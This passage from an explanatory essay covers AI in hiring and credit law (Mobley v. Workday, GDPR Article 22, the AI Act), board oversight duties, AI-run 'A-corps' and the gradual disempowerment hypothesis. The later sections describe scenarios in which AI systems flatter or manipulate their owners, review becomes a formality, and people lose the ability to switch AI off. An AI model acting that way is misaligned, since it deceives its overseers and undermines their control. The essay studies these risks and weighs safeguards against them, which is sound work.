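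The case has since grown. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* records that in July the court included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday acquired later. In March 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims over age, according to HR Dive (2026).

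On 22 June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software picks up signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday replied in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

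Workday says its tools don't make hiring decisions, which may be formally true but doesn't settle who has real authority. If an employer receives 500 applications and a recruiter opens only the 20 that the software ranks highest, the software has in effect rejected the other 480 before the recruiter makes a choice.

### The right to a human decision in Europe

If Nadia applied in Germany, she could also rely on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists online credit refusals and automated recruitment as examples.

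Firms can still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if a law authorises it. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Nadia could then explain the gap in her employment to someone with the power to reconsider the decision.

The word "solely" seems to let a firm avoid the rule easily, by adding a person who nearly always follows the software. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

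The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank might be unable to explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no duty to.

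This reasoning would probably also apply to Nadia's rejection. If the retailer nearly always follows the ranking, the ranking could itself count as the decision, and the supplier would have duties towards her. That resembles the result in Mobley's case, though the American court relied on employment law and the European court on data protection law.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice also clarified what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to understand which of her personal data the assessment had used and how, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. For Nadia, a useful explanation might be that she would have ranked in the top 20% without the gap in her employment. She could then explain the gap, which she wouldn't know to do if she were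 told only her score of 37.

### Does approving everything count as oversight?

Suppose the retailer responds to these rules by having a recruiter confirm every rejection. He reviews 400 in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, and reverses two. Neither Article 22 nor the guidance on it limits how often a reviewer can agree with the system. The guidance, from European data protection authorities, does require the oversight to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

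A recruiter who approves 99.5% of the software's decisions may still be reviewing them properly, because the software may rarely be wrong. A court would learn more from what happens when applicants object. If 200 rejected applicants send new information and the recruiter reverses none of the rejections, his review is probably a formality. It would also matter whether he can see the full application and whether his employer discourages reversals, as Amazon's push to automate discouraged managers from overriding stock orders.

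Courts have examined whether human review of an automated decision was more than a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, so the decisions still counted as automated.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, suppliers have a separate duty to design high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Suppliers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under another article, the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with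 the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in hiring and credit.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to check each decision. A supplier might comply by providing clear explanations and a working override button, even if the retailer gives its recruiter only 72 seconds per applicant. It is less clear whether the retailer complies, because a recruiter with training and authority may still lack time. The experiments on reviewers' attention suggest that training alone won't be enough when the software is usually right. The law would be more effective if regulators asked firms to show how often their reviewers catch known mistakes.

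### What a board of directors may delegate

A company's board of directors is ultimately responsible for how the company uses software. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the board must manage the business or direct others who do. It can appoint officers and agents and let them make nearly all the company's decisions. This general rule does not prevent the board from letting software set prices or reject applicants.

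Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so a company can't appoint an AI agent to its board. Directors can consider an AI's advice on whether to buy a rival, but they must cast the votes themselves. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It is unclear how far this protection would cover a software recommendation that no employee or expert vouches for.

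Directors also have to monitor what they have delegated. Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, they must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious legal problems to them, and must not knowingly ignore warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no regular process for discussing food safety.

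A lender whose software approves every loan is in a similar position to Blue Bell, because illegal discrimination would threaten its whole business. Its board should at least receive regular reports on complaints and on whom the software refuses. The comparison is weaker for a retailer like Nadia's, whose main business isn't hiring. After a single trader's losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995, an English court likewise held that directors who delegate must still supervise.

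The duty to monitor wouldn't help Nadia directly, because directors owe it to the company. Shareholders who sue over it have to show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Courts have also been reluctant to apply it to ordinary business risks, so a board that ignores a pricing program's losses is much safer from liability than one that ignores evidence that the program breaks the law.

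### Companies run by AI agents

All these rules assume that somebody can identify the firm behind a decision. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case where that is difficult. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults AI agents from several companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell who was behind the one that approved the connection.

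The paper separates two legal problems. The first is finding the people behind an AI agent, so that the law can hold them liable if they were careless. The second is working out which AI agents act together towards the same goals, because the paper proposes penalising the agents themselves. It argues that penalising only the owner deters little when the owner couldn't have predicted or prevented the harm.

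One proposed solution is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. People would own it and have to disclose their ownership, but AI agents would run it. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. A managing agent would hold a digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, for example to read emails or to spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check an agent's permission before dealing with it, and anything the agent did with a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's act.

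If an A-corp caused harm, its victims could claim its assets. Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of losing assets to influence the agents, whatever their goals, because they need money and computing power to achieve those goals. A managing agent would have reason to obey the law and to keep the A-corp's key from agents with other aims. A-corps that chose badly would lose their assets and disappear.

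Nobody has tested this scheme, which depends on AI agents guarding their assets much better than some did in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation. Owners could also undermine it by taking the profits out as dividends, as the paper acknowledges. An agent has less to lose if its owner regularly empties the account.

Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the liability of an A-corp's owners to what they had invested, as with ordinary companies. If an A-corp with $20,000 caused $300,000 of damage, its victims could recover at most $20,000 from it. To get more, they would have to show that the owner was careless or meet another legal exception. Arbel and colleagues think limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, and are willing to change the rule if it works badly. Compulsory insurance would protect victims better from the start.

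They don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps by choice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-run vehicle never had the chance to check who was behind it, and criminals may prefer anonymity. They therefore want the law eventually to require AI agents that take significant actions in public to register, and to require businesses to verify those agents, much as banks verify their customers.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued instead for banning algorithms from running businesses, because they would be most useful for crime. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl would leave responsibility with people and the firms that deploy AI agents. That seems better for a case like Nadia's, because the retailer and its supplier are easy to identify, and a firm could put risky software in an A-corp with little money to limit its liability. The US Supreme Court said in 1978, in a passage that the Mobley ruling quotes,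 that employers can't avoid their responsibilities by delegating discrimination to "corporate shells". A-corps would be more useful where no established firm backs an agent.

Another objection is that successful A-corps would accumulate resources until AI agents managed much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that even without A-corps, the profits from automation would go to somebody, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries, or let them grow only if they had a good record. This is a fair answer to the worry about inequality, but it is less convincing about control, because it assumes that voters and lawmakers would keep their power over companies that had become essential to the economy.

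Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, but said in 2020 that AI systems should not have legal personality. These positions don't clearly exclude A-corps, because the legal person would be the company and not the AI. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies that people govern partly through software. The owner of an ordinary company can also let an AI agent run it day to day, as Andon Labs did with its café in Stockholm.

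## How separate delegations could add up to a loss of human control

Letting software order the milk, screen job applicants or run a café can be sensible in each case. According to the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, enough of these decisions together could leave people with little influence over the economy, even if nobody intended it and no AI system tried to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this hypothesis to the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, their argument comes down to four premises:

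1. Economies serve people partly because they need human labour and judgment.
2. Once AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, competition rewards the firms that delegate more to it.
3. Human income and human decisions then shrink as shares of the whole economy.
4. With less need for people, the economy drifts away from what people want.

A firm's need for human workers limits what its owner can do. Suppose a dairy's owner wants to sell spoiled milk. She needs workers to bottle it and drivers to deliver it, and any of them can refuse or call an inspector. If machines do all this work, only the law and her customers can stop her. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much workers restrain firms because no economy has ever been without this restraint.

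Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose people direct $90 of every $100 spent in an economy, and AI systems direct the rest. Years later the economy is ten times as large, and people direct $200 of every $1,000. They are more than twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%, which is relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer get what they need. If AI-run firms bid up the price of land, energy and food fivefold, the $200 buys only as much of these as $40 did before.

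People could try to prevent this through politics, but Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from AI to spend money influencing laws and public opinion. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to citizens. The researchers conclude that this could end in human extinction, even if each AI system does what its designers intend.

### From the ascended economy to the production web

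The idea predates today's AI agents. In the 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software, and each change raises profits. An automated investment fund then buys the company, which now makes batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but hardly any of its output reaches a person.

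Alexander also describes a smaller loop, in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two companies could trade forever without a human customer. But he doubts anyone would pay to set this up. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and people should remain the ultimate shareholders. Such a loop would have to arise by accident, as when two booksellers' programs drove up the price of a book on Amazon.

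Alexander thought a long chain of companies was a more likely way to lose touch with human wishes. If each of a hundred companies in a chain preserved 99% of what the one before it wanted, and the losses compounded, only about 37% of the original wishes would survive. He didn't expect the future to look like this, mainly because he thought superintelligent AI would arrive before such an economy could develop.

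Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a different mechanism in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure, and these can diverge from what people want. Profit is a reasonable measure of how well a company serves its customers until software finds ways to raise it by manipulating them. An investor's wealth on paper can grow while her control over resources shrinks, because the advisers who report on her investments have learned to tell her what she likes to hear. People would fix some of these problems, but the fixes would eventually become too complicated to make without AI. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong.

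In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In this scenario, companies adopt software that assists managers, then let it manage. The most automated companies negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and machinery. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content, and by the time they find out, everyone depends on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

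Critch tells three versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of losing their business to digital currencies. All three end the same way because competition to produce more drives each of them. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up.

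Even if each company's software serves its shareholders, it could go on producing things that no shareholder wants. One possible reason is that the board gives up control to save time. Suppose the board must approve every large contract, which takes a week, while rivals' software signs in an hour. The board tells its software to sign without approval, and the software does so. Each board might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that did so alone would lose out to its rivals.

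Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe the same process as a series of "apparently sensible decisions, each justified by time saved or costs reduced". They compare the result to an electricity grid, which a country could switch off in principle but never would because of the consequences.

### Testing the premises against real firms

Firms' need for workers gives workers influence, as it did in the Pakistani football factories. It is less certain whether citizens' influence over government also depends on the state needing their work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares a state that lives on AI revenue to states that live on oil. It describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for extensive public services but citizens have little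 say in government. These two countries are better examples of relative than of absolute disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so democratic institutions that already exist can survive such revenue.

There is good evidence that competition rewards delegating some narrow decisions, such as approving car loans. But the car-parts retailer did better when merchants could override its software on newer products. The evidence suggests that competition does not reward delegating whole businesses. None of the companies in Andon Labs' 77-hour trial made a profit, and fixed rules beat every language model in Chen and colleagues' simulation. These results could soon be out of date because the agents are improving quickly.

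Competition could also displace human judgment while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people working without AI will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If such a team is more productive, it can win business even when its work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone.

The change could also be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can combine human and machine workers. In some conditions, each firm gradually reduces its human share as AI improves. In others, firms are either all human or all machine, and a small improvement in AI can put every human firm out of business at once. Suppose human firms can make a chair for $100 and machine firms for $101. If the machine firms' cost falls by $2, to $99, customers have no reason to buy from the human firms. Someone tracking only employment in human firms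 would have seen no warning.

Human decisions have already become a smaller share of the total in some markets. Amazon's software orders most of what its managers used to order, and two suppliers' programs submit the bids for many large Australian batteries. But people still own the batteries and receive the profits, and most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect on employment. The premise that the human shares of decisions and income shrink together is therefore partly a forecast, because the evidence so far shows a decline only in decisions.

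*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models "breakaway", which happens when capital and AI labour generate enough saving to maintain and extend automation. Suppose automated firms earn $100 billion a year and their owners reinvest $60 billion. If replacing old machines and continuing to automate costs $50 billion, the process can continue without savings from workers' wages. If it costs $80 billion, somebody else has to provide the other $20 billion. Breakaway would remove one reason the economy needs workers, but the owners could still decide to spend the money on something else.

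The evidence for drift is the weakest. Software at the German petrol stations and at Uber seems to have helped some people at the expense of others. That is a reason to worry about who controls the software, but it doesn't show people losing control of the economy altogether. The flash crash and the $24 million book are closer examples, because nobody wanted either outcome, but the crash was brief and the book's price harmed hardly anyone.

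### Checking 500 decisions a day

Suppose a firm's reviewers can check 500 decisions a day. If its software makes 1,000 a day, they can check half. If that rises to 10,000, they can check only 5%, and the firm would need ten times as many reviewers to check half. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents that act faster than people can review, and warns that review can become a formality long before anything visibly fails.

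But reviewers can find a common fault without seeing every decision. The table shows the chance that they find at least one mistake if they check a random 500 of 10,000 decisions. The last column assumes that they notice 41% of the mistakes in the decisions they check, as the managers who reviewed an AI tool's documents did in Wiles and colleagues' experiment.

| Mistakes among 10,000 decisions | Reviewers notice every mistake they see | Reviewers notice 41% |
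|---|---|---|
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 1 | 5% | 2% |

Sampling works for faults that recur. Within a week, even the less attentive reviewers would probably find a fault that causes ten mistakes a day. Sampling is nearly useless against a single disastrous decision, and it is too slow for a failure like Knight Capital's.

Spending limits deal with that problem better, provided they apply to the total. A limit of $200 per order still lets software spend $2 million on 10,000 orders. If orders normally total $80,000 a day, a daily limit of $100,000 would stop the software soon after something went wrong. But a spending limit doesn't protect an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects, since rejecting her costs the firm nothing.

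The firm can also choose which decisions its reviewers see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends on this choice as well as on the reviewers' competence, though it didn't test how reviewers performed. If the software flags its 500 least certain decisions, they may include most of its mistakes, but not the ones it makes confidently. Reviewing 400 flagged decisions and 100 random ones instead would let the firm estimate how many mistakes the flags miss.

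*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes limiting how much material reaches reviewers. The limit shouldn't depend on judging the content, because an AI filter could make the same kinds of mistakes the reviewers are there to catch, and a human filter would use up the reviewers' time. A firm could, for example, allow each department's agents to submit 50 contracts a day. The remaining contracts would have to wait, and the delay would put the firm at a disadvantage against faster competitors.

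None of this helps if the software's objective is wrong. Every trip that a dispatch program assigns may look reasonable on its own while drivers' hourly pay falls, so a reviewer could check 500 trips a day for a year and find nothing to correct. Somebody with the power to change the software's goal has to look at the totals, including those it wasn't told to improve. With that oversight and limits on total spending, a supermarket can safely let software order nearly all its stock, because mistakes cost little and show up quickly. The same safeguards would be much weaker for hiring, where mistakes can stay hidden.

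### Would owners still be in charge?

Tom Davidson, who studies the risk that AI will concentrate power, doubts that the argument holds if AI systems do what their owners want. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he objects to the assumption that handing over decisions is bad. Human managers can be selfish and incompetent, and a faithful AI could carry out an owner's wishes better than they do. The studies of the hiring test and the hotels partly support him, because they suggest that some firms would do better if their managers had less say.

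Even software that understands and obeys its owner doesn't guarantee that the owner stays involved. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds the premise that people will set up AI systems to act without their owners' control, because owners who insist on being consulted will lose to those who don't. An owner could still judge the software by its results, but only if she can understand those results and her measure of success matches what she cares about.

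Davidson also doubts that software would stay slightly unfaithful for long, since firms could use millions of AI systems to correct the problem. That would help only if the people in charge wanted it corrected, and he concedes that they might come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks.

Davidson also objects that if AI systems own nothing and earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition from their own copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remained. He sees no reason why competition would lead firms to let AI systems own property, because a firm can keep all the profit a program makes even when nobody supervises it. Arbel and colleagues similarly point out that the owner of an AI-run company won't want it to spend its assets on the AI's own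 aims.

This objection is strong against the claim that everyone would become poor, but weaker against the claim that people would lose control, because people can own things without directing them. Mowshowitz makes this point against the economist Tyler Cowen, who he says wrongly assumes that people will control every AI system they own. Shareholders in large companies already leave most decisions to others and rely on being able to dismiss the managers. For the owners of an AI system, the equivalent is the right to replace it.

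Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people might in practice lose the right to remove AI systems, because they would have no alternative to them and the systems could stop anyone who tried. By then, almost everyone active in the economy, human or AI, would oppose going back.

Amazon's stock ordering shows that a company can depend on software without losing all control over it. The company could hardly go back to ordering by hand, but it can replace one forecasting model with another. An owner who can't do without software still has considerable control if she can choose among several suppliers and tell which is best. She has less if there are only two suppliers, or if she needs the software's own reports to judge how well it works.

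### Power for a few people

Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power to a few. If nobody needs workers, those who own no capital lose their income and leverage, while the owners, executives and officials who control AI keep theirs. He asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers. There are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and their advisers would warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite faithful AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from unfaithful AI.

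He also sketches the best case he can for the opposite view. Suppose there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models. Customers prefer AI systems that please them, and many people come to think it is fine for AI to pursue its own aims. The cautious minority uses less AI and so owns a shrinking share of the economy. Delegating more helps each person get ahead of her neighbours but leaves people as a whole with less control.

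Whether a few billionaires or nobody controls the economy may make little difference to a warehouse worker whom no firm needs any more, but it matters a great deal for deciding what to do. Competition law and wider share ownership can take power away from a few people, but neither helps much if even they can't control the system.

### States, and firms that already escape control

Davidson expects a gradual process to give governments time to intervene. He suggests leaving most of the work until later, when they could study the problem as it appears and use AI to help solve it. Governments' record so far is mixed. Lawmakers have restricted rent software and personalised prices, but Uber's Dutch fine came eight years after the first suspensions, and the EU has postponed its oversight rules for hiring and credit software. Delays like these matter more if automation is spreading quickly.

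In one of Critch's stories, countries with loose rules attract automated companies and grow rich, and stricter countries either relax their own rules or fall behind. Countries compete in a similar way on corporate taxes, though governments still collect them. Mowshowitz adds that people could lose the ability to change course years before they suffer any obvious harm.

A more sceptical response is that none of this is new, since large firms already lobby governments, avoid taxes and pursue profit in ways that no individual shareholder, worker or customer can stop. Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate misconduct. The difference, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, is that even the largest firm still needs people, including engineers who can quit, accountants who can report fraud and drivers who can strike. A century of experience with big companies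 is therefore weak evidence of how companies without employees would behave.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled at systems that order stock well but can't run a firm, people would keep many of the jobs that give them influence. Recent progress has been fast enough to make it risky to rely on a stall, but the gradual accounts do depend on progress continuing.

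### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute is over whether firms that consult people less really outcompete others, whether owners can tell when software serves them badly, and whether governments can act together in time. Nobody yet knows the answers, so forecasts differ widely. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts the probability that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. That figure is a personal judgement, and no measurement so far could confirm or refute it.

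Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose an elderly man lets an AI system manage his savings, and it does better than he ever did. Someone who cares about results will say he has lost nothing, since he has more money for the things he wants. Someone who thinks making one's own decisions is part of a good life will say he has lost some agency, even if he is happy with the arrangement. Davidson takes the first view and compares human control over important decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them.

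*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that people could be numerous and prosperous and still have permanently lost their influence over civilisation. Whether they have lost it depends partly on a value judgment about which kinds of influence matter. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A similar test applies to the man's savings. He has delegated a task if he can read the statements, understand the main choices and move his money elsewhere. Otherwise, he depends on the system continuing to act in his interest, even if it has served him perfectly so far.

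*Who's in Charge?*, which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, likewise doesn't treat deferring to AI as a problem in itself, since people defer to doctors and electricians every day. The disagreement about values is sharpest when humanity as a whole defers, because then there is no one else to ask for a second opinion.

### Attempts to measure it

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. No official statistics measure either. Existing figures mostly count how many firms or people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that such figures don't separate uses that give people more power from those that take it away. For example, a programmer who has AI write all her code may control more than she did before. The post suggests combining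 usage figures with interviews and other studies of how people in a given job use AI.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend tracking how many humans belong to the groups whose agreement settles a decision. Suppose a bank's loan committee has five members and decides by majority. If software takes one seat and later a second, the three remaining people can still outvote it. When it takes a third, the software can decide alone, even though this replacement looks the same from outside as the first two.

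They also advise organisations to test whether people could take decisions back. This may be the more useful measure, because nobody has to agree on how much delegation is too much. Having loan officers judge a sample of applications would show whether they still had the skill, but not whether they could handle the volume. To test that, a bank could switch off its software for a week each year. If the backlog doubled every year, the bank would know that it was becoming less able to use its right to switch off the software.

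### Remedies and what each would change

The proposed remedies attack different premises, so they can't simply replace one another.

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tax AI use or AI profits and pay the money to people | People's share of income shrinks | Restores income but not decisions |
| Give every citizen shares in automated companies | People's share of income shrinks | Small shareholders have little say |
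| Require human approval of important decisions | People's share of decisions shrinks | Approvers may lack time or knowledge |
| Give people AI delegates that argue for their interests | People's share of decisions shrinks | People must be able to tell whether a delegate is faithful |
| Agree on common limits to automation | Competition rewards more delegation | Firms and countries gain by breaking the agreement |
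| Keep staff who can take over, and test them | The economy no longer needs human judgment | Costs money every year and may never be used |

*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. If a country's AI systems processed a quadrillion tokens a year, a tax of $10 per million tokens would raise $10 billion, provided firms didn't use less AI or move it abroad. Mowshowitz doubts that a tax on AI income could stay separate from other taxes, since nearly all income may come to involve AI. The money would protect people from absolute disempowerment only as long as the government chose to pay it, so political control over the government would matter more than before.

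Kulveit and colleagues also propose restricting what AI systems can own and requiring people to oversee key decisions. Mowshowitz expects firms to get round such rules by hiring people to sign whatever the AI decides. Reviewers could also end up doing this without anyone intending to cheat, as the example of the recruiter with 72 seconds per application shows. A rule that set a minimum time per decision, or required firms to show that reviewers catch planted errors, would be harder to evade but would cost more.

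Limits that apply to every competitor could remove the competitive pressure to automate in Critch's stories, but they are the hardest to arrange. Rival firms that agreed to automate more slowly might break cartel laws, so a government would probably have to set the limits. There is no equivalent authority over countries. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and Mowshowitz finds all the known options terrible.

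*Position* calls for taxes to be in place before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens, whereas Davidson would wait until the problem is better understood. One possible compromise is to pass a tax that takes effect only if a published figure crosses a threshold, such as wages falling below 40% of national income. Legislators would vote on it while they still depended on workers, and firms would pay nothing if the forecast turned out to be wrong.
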